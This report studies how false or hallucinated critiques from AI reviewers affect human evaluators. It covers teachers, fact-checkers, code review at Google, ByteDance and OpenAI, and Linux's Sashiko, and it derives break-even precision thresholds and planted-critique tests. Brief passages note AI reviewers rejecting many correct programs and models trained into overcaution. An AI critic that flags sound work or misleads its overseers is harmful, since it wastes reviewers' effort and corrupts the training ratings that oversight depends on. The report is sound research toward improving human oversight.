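| Suggested grade of 5 was... | Fair grade | Average error, "colleague" grade | Average error, "AI" grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error for the harsh grade by 0.30 points, or 22%, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. The label had no detectable effect for the lenient grade. So teachers corrected unfair criticism less fully when they thought it came from AI. This is worrying for AI critics, because a hallucinated flaw is always an error on the harsh side.

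Monash Business School, where one of the researchers works, says in *AI blind spot* that teachers were less likely to correct the harsh grade. The study's main measure is how much they corrected it, not how many of them left it unchanged. The difference was also small compared with the error that remained under either label. The teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily have worked out the fair grade, but on average they removed only about half of the error. It is unclear how much of the remaining error was due to the suggested grade, because no group graded the work without one.

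Megalokonomou's explanation is that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The teachers' ratings give this limited support. The teachers considered the AI less able than a human colleague whether it was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made.

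Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The experiment used predictions rather than written critiques, but it is a good reason not to assume that every expert will defer to AI.

### Why checking may not expose a false claim

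Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people who investigate a false claim can become more confident in it. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then revised their estimates after seeing GPT-4's answer. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

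The participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%. Seeing its answer and doing their own research both made them more confident in that answer, even when it was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The questions did not improve their overall accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to point a novice in the right direction.

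One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contrary information is a good reason for confidence only if the research would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right and research never casts doubt on a right answer. Finding nothing wrong should then raise confidence to 94% if research exposes 80% of wrong answers, but only to 77% if it exposes 10%. A novice who spends 20 minutes reading about surgery is probably closer to the 10% case.

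Recchia and colleagues studied belief in answers, not critiques, but the same reasoning could lead an evaluator to accept a hallucinated bug. The evaluator would look into the alleged problem, find nothing that rules it out, and become more certain that it is real.

The study also casts doubt on an earlier success at Anthropic, where researchers found in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they exchanged few messages with the model. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This can produce good scores, but it catches no errors on subjects the person doesn't know, where an evaluator most needs help.

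Explanations can also affect whether people accept a wrong answer. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Three of the five groups are the most relevant here:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
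|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations such as the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them. The figures support this only weakly. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. The study measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between the last two rows could be due to chance.

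Participants who saw both arguments read a case against every answer, including the right ones, yet they accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. A false critique may do less damage if the evaluator can also read a defence of the answer. A preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues is less encouraging. Participants who saw arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the model and 75% for the model alone.

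A much larger study at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), separated an AI fact-checker's evidence from its verdict. People judged whether single sentences written by AI were factually accurate, and different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. The table covers the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least certain. It judged about 60% of them correctly.

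| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped a lot when correct, but when they were wrong, people did considerably worse than with no help. Neither on-screen warnings that the AI could be misleading nor bonuses for accuracy prevented this. Search results and quotations alone helped less, but did no detectable harm.

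### Whether evaluators become more sceptical with practice

Jain and colleagues came closest to studying change over time. They ran several rounds with the same pool of people, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% in the first round to 83% in the last. By the last round, the search results and quotations no longer helped on the hardest sentences. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on those sentences from 74% to 70%.

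The AI's verdicts lowered these practised evaluators' accuracy, so the evaluators had not learned to ignore them. But the study compared groups drawn from a changing pool rather than tracking individuals, and many participants may have had little experience with this form of help. It also didn't vary how often the fact-checker was right.

Evaluators may be slow to develop distrust because they rarely find out which critiques were false. The students who ignored unreliable alarms in Manzey and colleagues' experiments had practised with feedback and seen the alarm's record. A nurse who responds to a false alarm can see that the patient is fine. But an evaluator who accepts a hallucinated flaw usually submits the rating without learning of the mistake.

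No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied an AI critic's precision to see how evaluators responded, or followed individual evaluators for weeks to see whether they began to ignore its critiques. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment worked over several weeks, but GPT-4's accuracy didn't change and the analysis didn't compare early responses with later ones. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) measured trust only once, though it acknowledges advice to measure it repeatedly over a longer period.

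The best evidence about people who see AI critiques at work is a survey of developers at a large software company where AI comments on proposed code changes were already routine (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). Of about 1,200 who described how they responded to such comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, 56% said they dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them.

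These answers suggest neither widespread alarm fatigue nor blind acceptance. However, a developer could truthfully report checking comments without checking every one. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who had lost interest in AI comments may have been less likely to respond. Among the developers who described how they used AI for reviewing, 23% said they had it post comments automatically and unedited.

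Many of the developers were tired, but false comments may not have been the main cause. In the same survey, 56% said reviewing code drained them more than it had before AI-assisted programming, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Newman and colleagues attribute this to the number and size of the changes AI helps people write, and to authors who submit code they don't understand.

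*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which AAAI-26, a major AI conference, supplied AI-written reviews of submitted papers. In 320 written comments about the trial, people praised the reviews for being thorough and suggesting useful changes. They complained most often that the reviews misjudged a paper's novelty and importance, but also that they nitpicked, ran too long and contained factual errors.

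Developers and scientists may be harder to mislead because they know the material. A scientist can tell at once that a reviewer has misread her paper, whereas a freelancer with no medical training can't easily spot a mistake about surgery. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers were experts with the correct answers in front of them and still left much of the unfair grade in place.

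### False reports and backlogs in software security

Volunteers who maintain free software receive AI-written reports of supposed security flaws from strangers. One of the best-known cases is curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written text. Only about 5% of all the reports had identified a genuine vulnerability.

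Three or four members of curl's security team typically examined each report, and each person spent half an hour on it, or sometimes much longer. Even at half an hour per person, the team would spend 30 to 40 hours for every genuine vulnerability. About three-quarters of the reports were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor recognisable AI slop, so AI was not the only cause of this workload.

The team continued to consider security reports, but it required people to disclose their use of AI and threatened to ban those who submitted slop. At the end of January 2026, it also stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities, to reduce the incentive to send bad reports. Stenberg still welcomed useful AI-assisted criticism. In autumn 2025, he praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find problems in curl, and the project made dozens of fixes as a result. The team was selective in its distrust,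 much like the nurses who answered some kinds of alarm far faster than others.

Even correct reports can overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. Of the flaws VulnCheck counted, 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers.

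The reports without fixes may still be correct, and maintainers may have been confirming the flaws, preparing fixes or dealing with more urgent work. If each outstanding report took one hour to examine, the backlog would take one person more than two years of full-time work, although the work is spread over many projects. If most of the reports are already correct, raising the critic's precision would do little to shorten the backlog.

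## What the tolerated thresholds suggest for setting an AI critic

Nobody appears to have measured how many false critiques evaluators will accept before they stop reading them, so anyone who wants a limit for an AI critic has to borrow one from another field. The candidates count different things and come from very different kinds of evidence:

| Setting | Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from | Does it convert to precision? |
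|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, checks that stop a build | 0% | Effective false positives | Company rule | 100%, but only if "correct" means "acted on" |
| Google, comments in code review | Up to 10% | Effective false positives | Company rule, at first an arbitrary choice | At least 90%, on the same condition |
| Coverity | Under 20%, with trouble above 30% | Share of warnings that are wrong | Experience with customers | Yes: over 80%, with trouble below 70% |
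| Microsoft developers | Between 5% and 15% | Median limit on the share of false warnings | Survey | Yes: 85% to 95% |
| Security practitioners | 80% or more, for some | Stated tolerance for false positives | Interviews | Unclear, because some may have meant a ratio |
| Students busy with a tracking task | 25% to 39% | Range in which slow answers gave way to quick ones | Experiment | Already precision |
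| Students who couldn't check alarms | 50% to 70% | Range in which they began to answer nearly all alarms | Experiment | Already precision |
| Students who could check alarms | 10% | Lowest level tested, at which most still checked nearly every alarm | Experiment | Already precision |
| People with and without an aid | 65% to 70% | Reliability below which the aid did harm | Two syntheses of experiments | No, because it also counts correct silences |
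| US air traffic controllers | 58% | Highest share of false alerts at any centre, with no sign of neglect | Flight records | Yes: 42% |
| Nurses in Philadelphia | 87% in intensive care, 99% on a ward | Share of alarms that needed no action | Video | 13% and 1% actionable, but nurses didn't choose these levels |

Most of the software figures convert to a precision between 80% and 95%. The companies may not have set their limits independently, which weakens their agreement as evidence. In the experiments and the flight records, people responded even when precision was much lower, if they had time to check.

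The figures reported for AI code reviewers already in use are no easier to compare. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 75% precision for a reviewer with over 12,000 weekly users at ByteDance. For Go code, developers later changed the flagged lines for about 27% of the comments they saw. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they can leave false findings unmarked.

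By Google's definition, about half of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer and up to three-quarters of those from ByteDance's would be effective false positives, far above the 10% limit. Both companies kept their reviewers running, but that doesn't prove their developers are satisfied, since OpenAI's reviewer runs automatically on every proposed change.

An AI critic's hit rate depends on whether it is counted per review or per comment, a distinction at issue in a dispute among Linux kernel developers over Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) recounts that Andrew Morton wants to make the reviews mandatory for memory-management code and cites a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this is the rate per review, not per comment. The reviews in that analysis averaged 2.3 findings. If each finding had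 the same independent chance of being right, a precision of about 33% would be enough for 60% of reviews to contain a real bug.

One maintainer wrote in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that Sashiko's false positive rate had to come down "a fair bit" before its reviews went out by email. But pbonzini (2026) reported in *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on a Linux news site, that most of the developers they had discussed it with found the rate acceptable.

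### When a comment is worth reading

Instead of borrowing a limit, a company could work out when a comment is worth the reader's time. Trębacz and colleagues give an expression for this, which OpenAI's reviewer should make as large as possible:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Write p for the chance that the comment is correct, S for the benefit if it is, V for the cost of checking it and F for the harm if it is false. F doesn't include checking time, because the reader spends V on every comment. It covers things like a needless change to the code or an unfair rating. The comment is worth showing if

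pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

Moving the terms without p to the other side gives p(S + F) > V + F, so the break-even precision is

p = (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking takes 5 and a false alarm does 10 minutes' worth of harm. Break-even is then 15/70, or about 21%. If a correct comment saves only 20 minutes, break-even rises to 15/30, or 50%. These values and the others below are illustrations, not measurements:

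| Benefit if correct (S) | Checking (V) | Harm if false (F) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 15 | 10 | 36% |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| 4 minutes | 5 | 10 | none |

No precision is high enough in the last row, because even a correct comment saves less time than it takes to check. Trębacz and colleagues similarly note that a correct comment about a typo in someone's personal research notebook may have negative value. High benefits lower the precision needed. O'Callahan quotes an account of an extremely expensive tool that flags sound code at random but is still worthwhile for the bugs it catches.

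Checking time is hard to predict. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong and she found it was right only after investigating for an hour. If every comment took an hour to check, the first row's break-even would be 100%. The formula also assumes that readers recognise a correct comment after checking it. If they wrongly rejected half of the correct ones, S would in effect be 30 minutes and break-even would be 38%.

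### Why a critic should aim above break-even

The expression applies to one comment at a time, whereas a limit like Google's applies to the average of many. Suppose a critic could estimate each comment's chance of being right and showed every comment above the break-even point of 21%. If the chances for those comments were spread evenly between 21% and 100%, the critic's overall precision would be about 61%. If its overall precision were only 21%, a large share of its comments would probably be below break-even.

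False comments also make readers less attentive to later ones. Sun and colleagues found that developers facing many comments tended to ignore them all, which the researchers compared to alert fatigue, and that wrong comments early on badly damaged trust. For both reasons, they put precision before recall. Sadowski and colleagues say Google's developers are strongly inclined to ignore static analysis, and that any false positive gives them an excuse.

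F should include this lost attention. Suppose each false comment makes an evaluator one percentage point less likely to read each of the next 50 comments, 60% of which are correct. With the first row's values, reading one of those comments saves 27 minutes on average, so the lost attention adds 13.5 minutes to F and raises break-even from 21% to 34%. If each false comment made the evaluator five points less likely to read them, break-even would rise to 60%.

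Nobody has measured this loss for AI critics, so the formula can't yet justify a limit of 10% or any other figure. But it explains how a company could sensibly demand much higher precision than the time spent on a single comment would suggest. It also suggests being strictest at the start, when there are still many later comments to lose and evaluators have little besides the first few comments to judge the critic by.

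### Two critics compared

Consider an invented set of 1,000 answers, 200 of them flawed. Critic A flags 160 of the flawed answers and 240 of the sound ones. Critic B flags 100 of the flawed answers and 11 of the sound ones. The last two columns apply the same critics to a better model, which gives only 20 flawed answers in 1,000:

| | A, 200 flawed | B, 200 flawed | A, 20 flawed | B, 20 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
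| Flawed answers flagged | 160 | 100 | 16 | 10 |
| Sound answers flagged | 240 | 11 | 294 | 13 |
| Precision | 40% | 90% | 5% | 43% |
| Flaws found under probability matching | 64 | 90 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

If evaluators check every flag and always recognise a real flaw, they find 160 flaws with A and 100 with B. Under probability matching, they check 40% of A's flags and 90% of B's, so they find 64 flaws with A and 90 with B. Real evaluators probably wouldn't follow probability matching this closely, since most students who could check alarms checked nearly all of them unless they were busy. If evaluators still checked 90% of B's flags, they would find more flaws with A than with B as long as they checked more than 56% of A's flags.

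A finds more flaws than B, but it also raises more flags to check. At 5 minutes each, A's 400 flags would take 33 hours and B's 111 about 9. With S at 60 minutes and F at 10, B's flags would be worth slightly more overall, 5,335 minutes against A's 5,200, even though A's precision of 40% is almost twice the break-even level. If A flags everything that B does, only 60 of its other 289 flags are real flaws, a precision of 20.8%, which is just below the break-even of 21.4%. A would be the better choice if each flaw were worth more than about 62 minutes.

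*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports an example of this trade-off. On one set of programming problems, asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict as well as give it reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more for every faulty program it no longer accepted. On another set, faulty programs accepted fell from 4 to 0 and correct programs rejected rose from 43 to 120. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who has to deal with the rejections.

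When flawed answers become rarer, both critics lose precision for the base-rate reason given earlier. The same critic B that met a 10% limit on false flags would be wrong more often than right. Its flags would still be worth reading if finding each flaw were worth 60 minutes, but not if it were worth 20. AI models have had precision as low as A's on rare errors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 83 published scientific papers with 91 errors that their authors had confirmed, in which no model's precision exceeded 6.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but errors that survive peer review are bound to be few and hard to find.

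In the example so far, false flags have mainly wasted time, but they can also lead to wrong verdicts. If evaluators believe every flag, they will mark down 240 sound answers with A and 11 with B. Including the 40 flawed answers A misses, they would give 280 wrong verdicts with A, more than the 200 they would give by approving all 1,000 answers without reading them. With B, the total would be 111.

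A becomes the better critic again if evaluators reject enough of its false flags. If evaluators accept every true flag, and marking down a sound answer is as bad as missing a flaw, A produces fewer wrong verdicts than B as long as evaluators believe less than about 26% of the false flags. A company choosing between the two would therefore need to know how often its evaluators believe false flags, which it can't learn from the precedents in hospitals and software companies.

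### How evaluators differ from nurses and developers

Companies pay evaluators to judge answers, and reading critiques is part of that job. Developers who get warnings and nurses who hear alarms usually have other work to do. Evaluators can therefore tolerate a higher share of false positives, because people who had time to check alarms did so even when 90% were false. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study spent about 50 minutes on each critique, enough to examine four comments carefully. Paying by the answer or setting a tight quota would remove much of this advantage.

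Evaluators also can't uninstall the critic, so an AI company could in theory tolerate more false alarms than a toolmaker whose customers are free to leave. But the company also loses the clearest sign of a problem, which is users leaving. Like nurses who silence a monitor they can't remove, evaluators may submit ratings without reading the critic's comments, and the critic would still appear to be in regular use.

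A critique also contains an argument the evaluator can check, whereas most alarms are just a tone or a brief message. A sensible evaluator can therefore dismiss an absurd claim and still take the next one seriously. This should loosen the limit on false positives when the evaluator knows the subject, but an argument makes a false claim harder to reject when the evaluator doesn't. *ConceptRM* (2026) warns that AI review comments often sound authoritative even when they are wrong, so junior developers may accept them blindly while senior developers spend a lot of effort disproving them. Shape of Code similarly noted in 2010 that a developer who can't be bothered to work through a complicated static analysis warning may go along with it.

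The most important difference is that evaluators' ratings can be used to train models. A false alarm wastes one trip to a patient's bedside, but a false critique that changes a rating can affect how a model answers many later questions. False flags about unrelated things will partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but if the critic repeatedly objects to the same harmless habit, the model will learn to drop it. Using several evaluators per answer won't prevent this if they all read the same critique, as the four people in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* did.

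Training also makes missed flaws more harmful, because the model learns to repeat them, so S rises along with F. Suppose a missed flaw and an unfairly lowered rating each do 600 minutes' worth of harm. If evaluators believe every false flag, break-even is 605/1,200, or about 50%. If they believe only a fifth, the expected harm of a false flag is 120 minutes and break-even is 125/720, or about 17%. Checking time hardly affects these limits, which depend mainly on how often evaluators believe false flags.

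Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive automatic checks in training, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible, but want few false alarms from a reviewer whose comments developers read. They add that a model trained too hard to pass these checks may become overly cautious. A critic that advises evaluators doesn't fit either case exactly, because a person reads its comments and the resulting ratings then go into training. Its false alarms can't be tolerated as readily as those of an automatic check, since they may make the evaluator less attentive to its comments as well as distort the ratings.

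These differences are a reason to set separate limits on precision, with a looser limit than Google's for flags that only waste an evaluator's time and a stricter one for flags that an evaluator is likely to believe but can't check.

### Separate limits for different kinds of flag

Break-even precision falls as flaws become more serious, so a critic needs at least two precision thresholds. With the earlier values for checking and false alarms, a 6% chance of being right would justify reading a flag for a flaw worth four hours. A complaint about style may never be worth reading. At ByteDance, developers changed the code after 31% of comments about faulty conditional logic but only 6% of those about naming conventions. Sun and colleagues remove rules whose comments are usually correct but seldom lead to a change.

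The limit should also depend on what happens after a flag. Suppose a company is deciding whether a flag should lower a rating automatically or go to an evaluator first. A check takes 5 minutes and prevents four-fifths of the 600 minutes of harm from each false flag, or 480 minutes. If a share x of flags is false, checking prevents 480x minutes of harm per flag, so automating is better only if x is below about 1%. If evaluators also rejected some true flags, the company could automate with a somewhat higher share of false flags.

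That result is close to Google's limit of zero for checks that stop a build. Google also lets individual teams block changes with their own checks, but the teams that ask for this usually have highly specific checks that give no false positives. According to *Code Review*, the documentation for Anthropic's AI reviewer, the reviewer labels its findings by severity but never approves or blocks a change. If Sashiko became mandatory, as Morton proposes, its findings would come closer to blocking changes, so it would need a lower false-alarm rate than an optional service does.

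A reasonable starting point is to let a flag change a rating automatically only if fewer than 1% of such flags are false, to show evaluators serious flags that are right about half the time, and to hide style complaints unless an evaluator asks for them. The 50% figure is a judgement, set somewhat above break-even to allow for the attention that false flags waste. A company should lower it if evaluators keep reading the flags and rarely believe false ones, and raise it if evaluators stop reading them or believe false ones more often.

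Severity labels help only if they are accurate. If a critic calls every nitpick serious, evaluators will learn to ignore the label. The company should therefore measure precision separately for each label and count a nitpick labelled "serious" as a false alarm.

### Claims that are quick to check

A critic that makes its claims easier to check reduces both V and F, because evaluators spend less time on each flag and believe fewer false ones. If checking took 1 minute and a false alarm did 2 minutes' worth of harm, a flag worth 60 minutes would break even at a precision of about 5% instead of 21%. Developers seem to agree, since a small majority in Christakis and Bird's survey were most willing to accept false positives that were easy to recognise.

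One of CriticGPT's comments is a good example of a claim that is easy to check. A user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. An evaluator can confirm this in seconds by trying a file in "/safedir2", without trusting the critic or knowing much about security.

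The critic could run such a test itself and show the result. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. This extra checking takes time, but evaluators are rarely in a hurry. Anthropic's reviewer, which tries to filter out false positives before anyone sees them, takes about 20 minutes on average. In Christakis and Bird's survey, 57% of developers preferred a slower tool with fewer false positives to a faster, less accurate one.

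Some real flaws have no quick test, so requiring one with every flag would suppress warnings about subtle errors, much as Coverity's standards kept concurrency errors out of its product for years. A critic could instead present an untested suspicion as a question. When human reviewers raise concerns that prove unfounded, pbonzini observes, "we just call them questions". An evaluator might be less likely to mark down an answer over a question than over a confident claim, although nobody seems to have tested this with AI critics.

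### Planted critiques

A company can measure how its evaluators respond to critiques by mixing some it already knows to be true or false with the critic's own. Responses to these known critiques show how attentive evaluators are to true ones and how often they believe false ones.

True critiques are fairly easy to obtain. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code, the contractors also described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and these descriptions can serve as planted critiques. False critiques take more care, because an invented flaw may turn out to be real. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) reports that Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 known bugs that human reviewers had missed. He says false positives are much harder to measure, and asks for a vetted collection of faultless changes. A company would need a similar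 collection of sound answers.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a way to write the false critiques, in which language models add one kind of error at a time to accurate human critiques of video captions. Adding an invented fault would test whether evaluators believe it, and removing a real one would test whether they look for problems the critic didn't mention. The second test matters because Trębacz has seen developers begin to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. In the example with 200 flawed answers, 11% of the answers critic B doesn't flag are flawed.

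Planted errors should resemble the ones the critic makes. The mistaken objections in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* included requirements the user never stated, excessive worry about unusual inputs, and imagined runtime failures. An absurd error would be easier to reject and would make evaluators look more careful than they are.

The planted critiques also shouldn't change how reliable the critic seems. Adding 11 false critiques to B's 111 flags would lower the precision evaluators see from 90% to 82%. Planting nine true critiques for every false one would keep it at 90%. The company should tell evaluators that some critiques are tests and leave the ratings of those critiques out of the training data.

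Some evaluators should see the same answers without a critique, because people sometimes find a real flaw on their own or mark down a sound answer for their own reasons. The difference between the two groups is the critique's effect. With 100 planted false critiques and an acceptance rate of 26%, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a serious problem but too large to choose between critics A and B when the rate is close to the dividing line. The company should also look at individual evaluators where it has enough data, since the average can hide some who accept every critique and others who accept none.

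The right remedy depends on how evaluators respond to true and false critiques. If they ignore both, they probably distrust the critic or don't have time to read it, so the company should raise precision or reduce their workload. If they accept both, evidence they can check would be a better remedy than higher precision, which would reduce the number of unfair ratings but might make evaluators even more trusting. If they accept true critiques and reject false ones, the company can lower precision to catch more flaws.

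A small trial before the full launch would protect the critic's reputation while the company adjusts it. According to *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026), the developers of ext4, a Linux file system, first sent Sashiko's reviews only to each change's author and the maintainer, then expanded their use after people were satisfied that the false positive rate was low enough. The company should repeat the trial whenever the model under review improves noticeably, because the critic's precision will probably have fallen.
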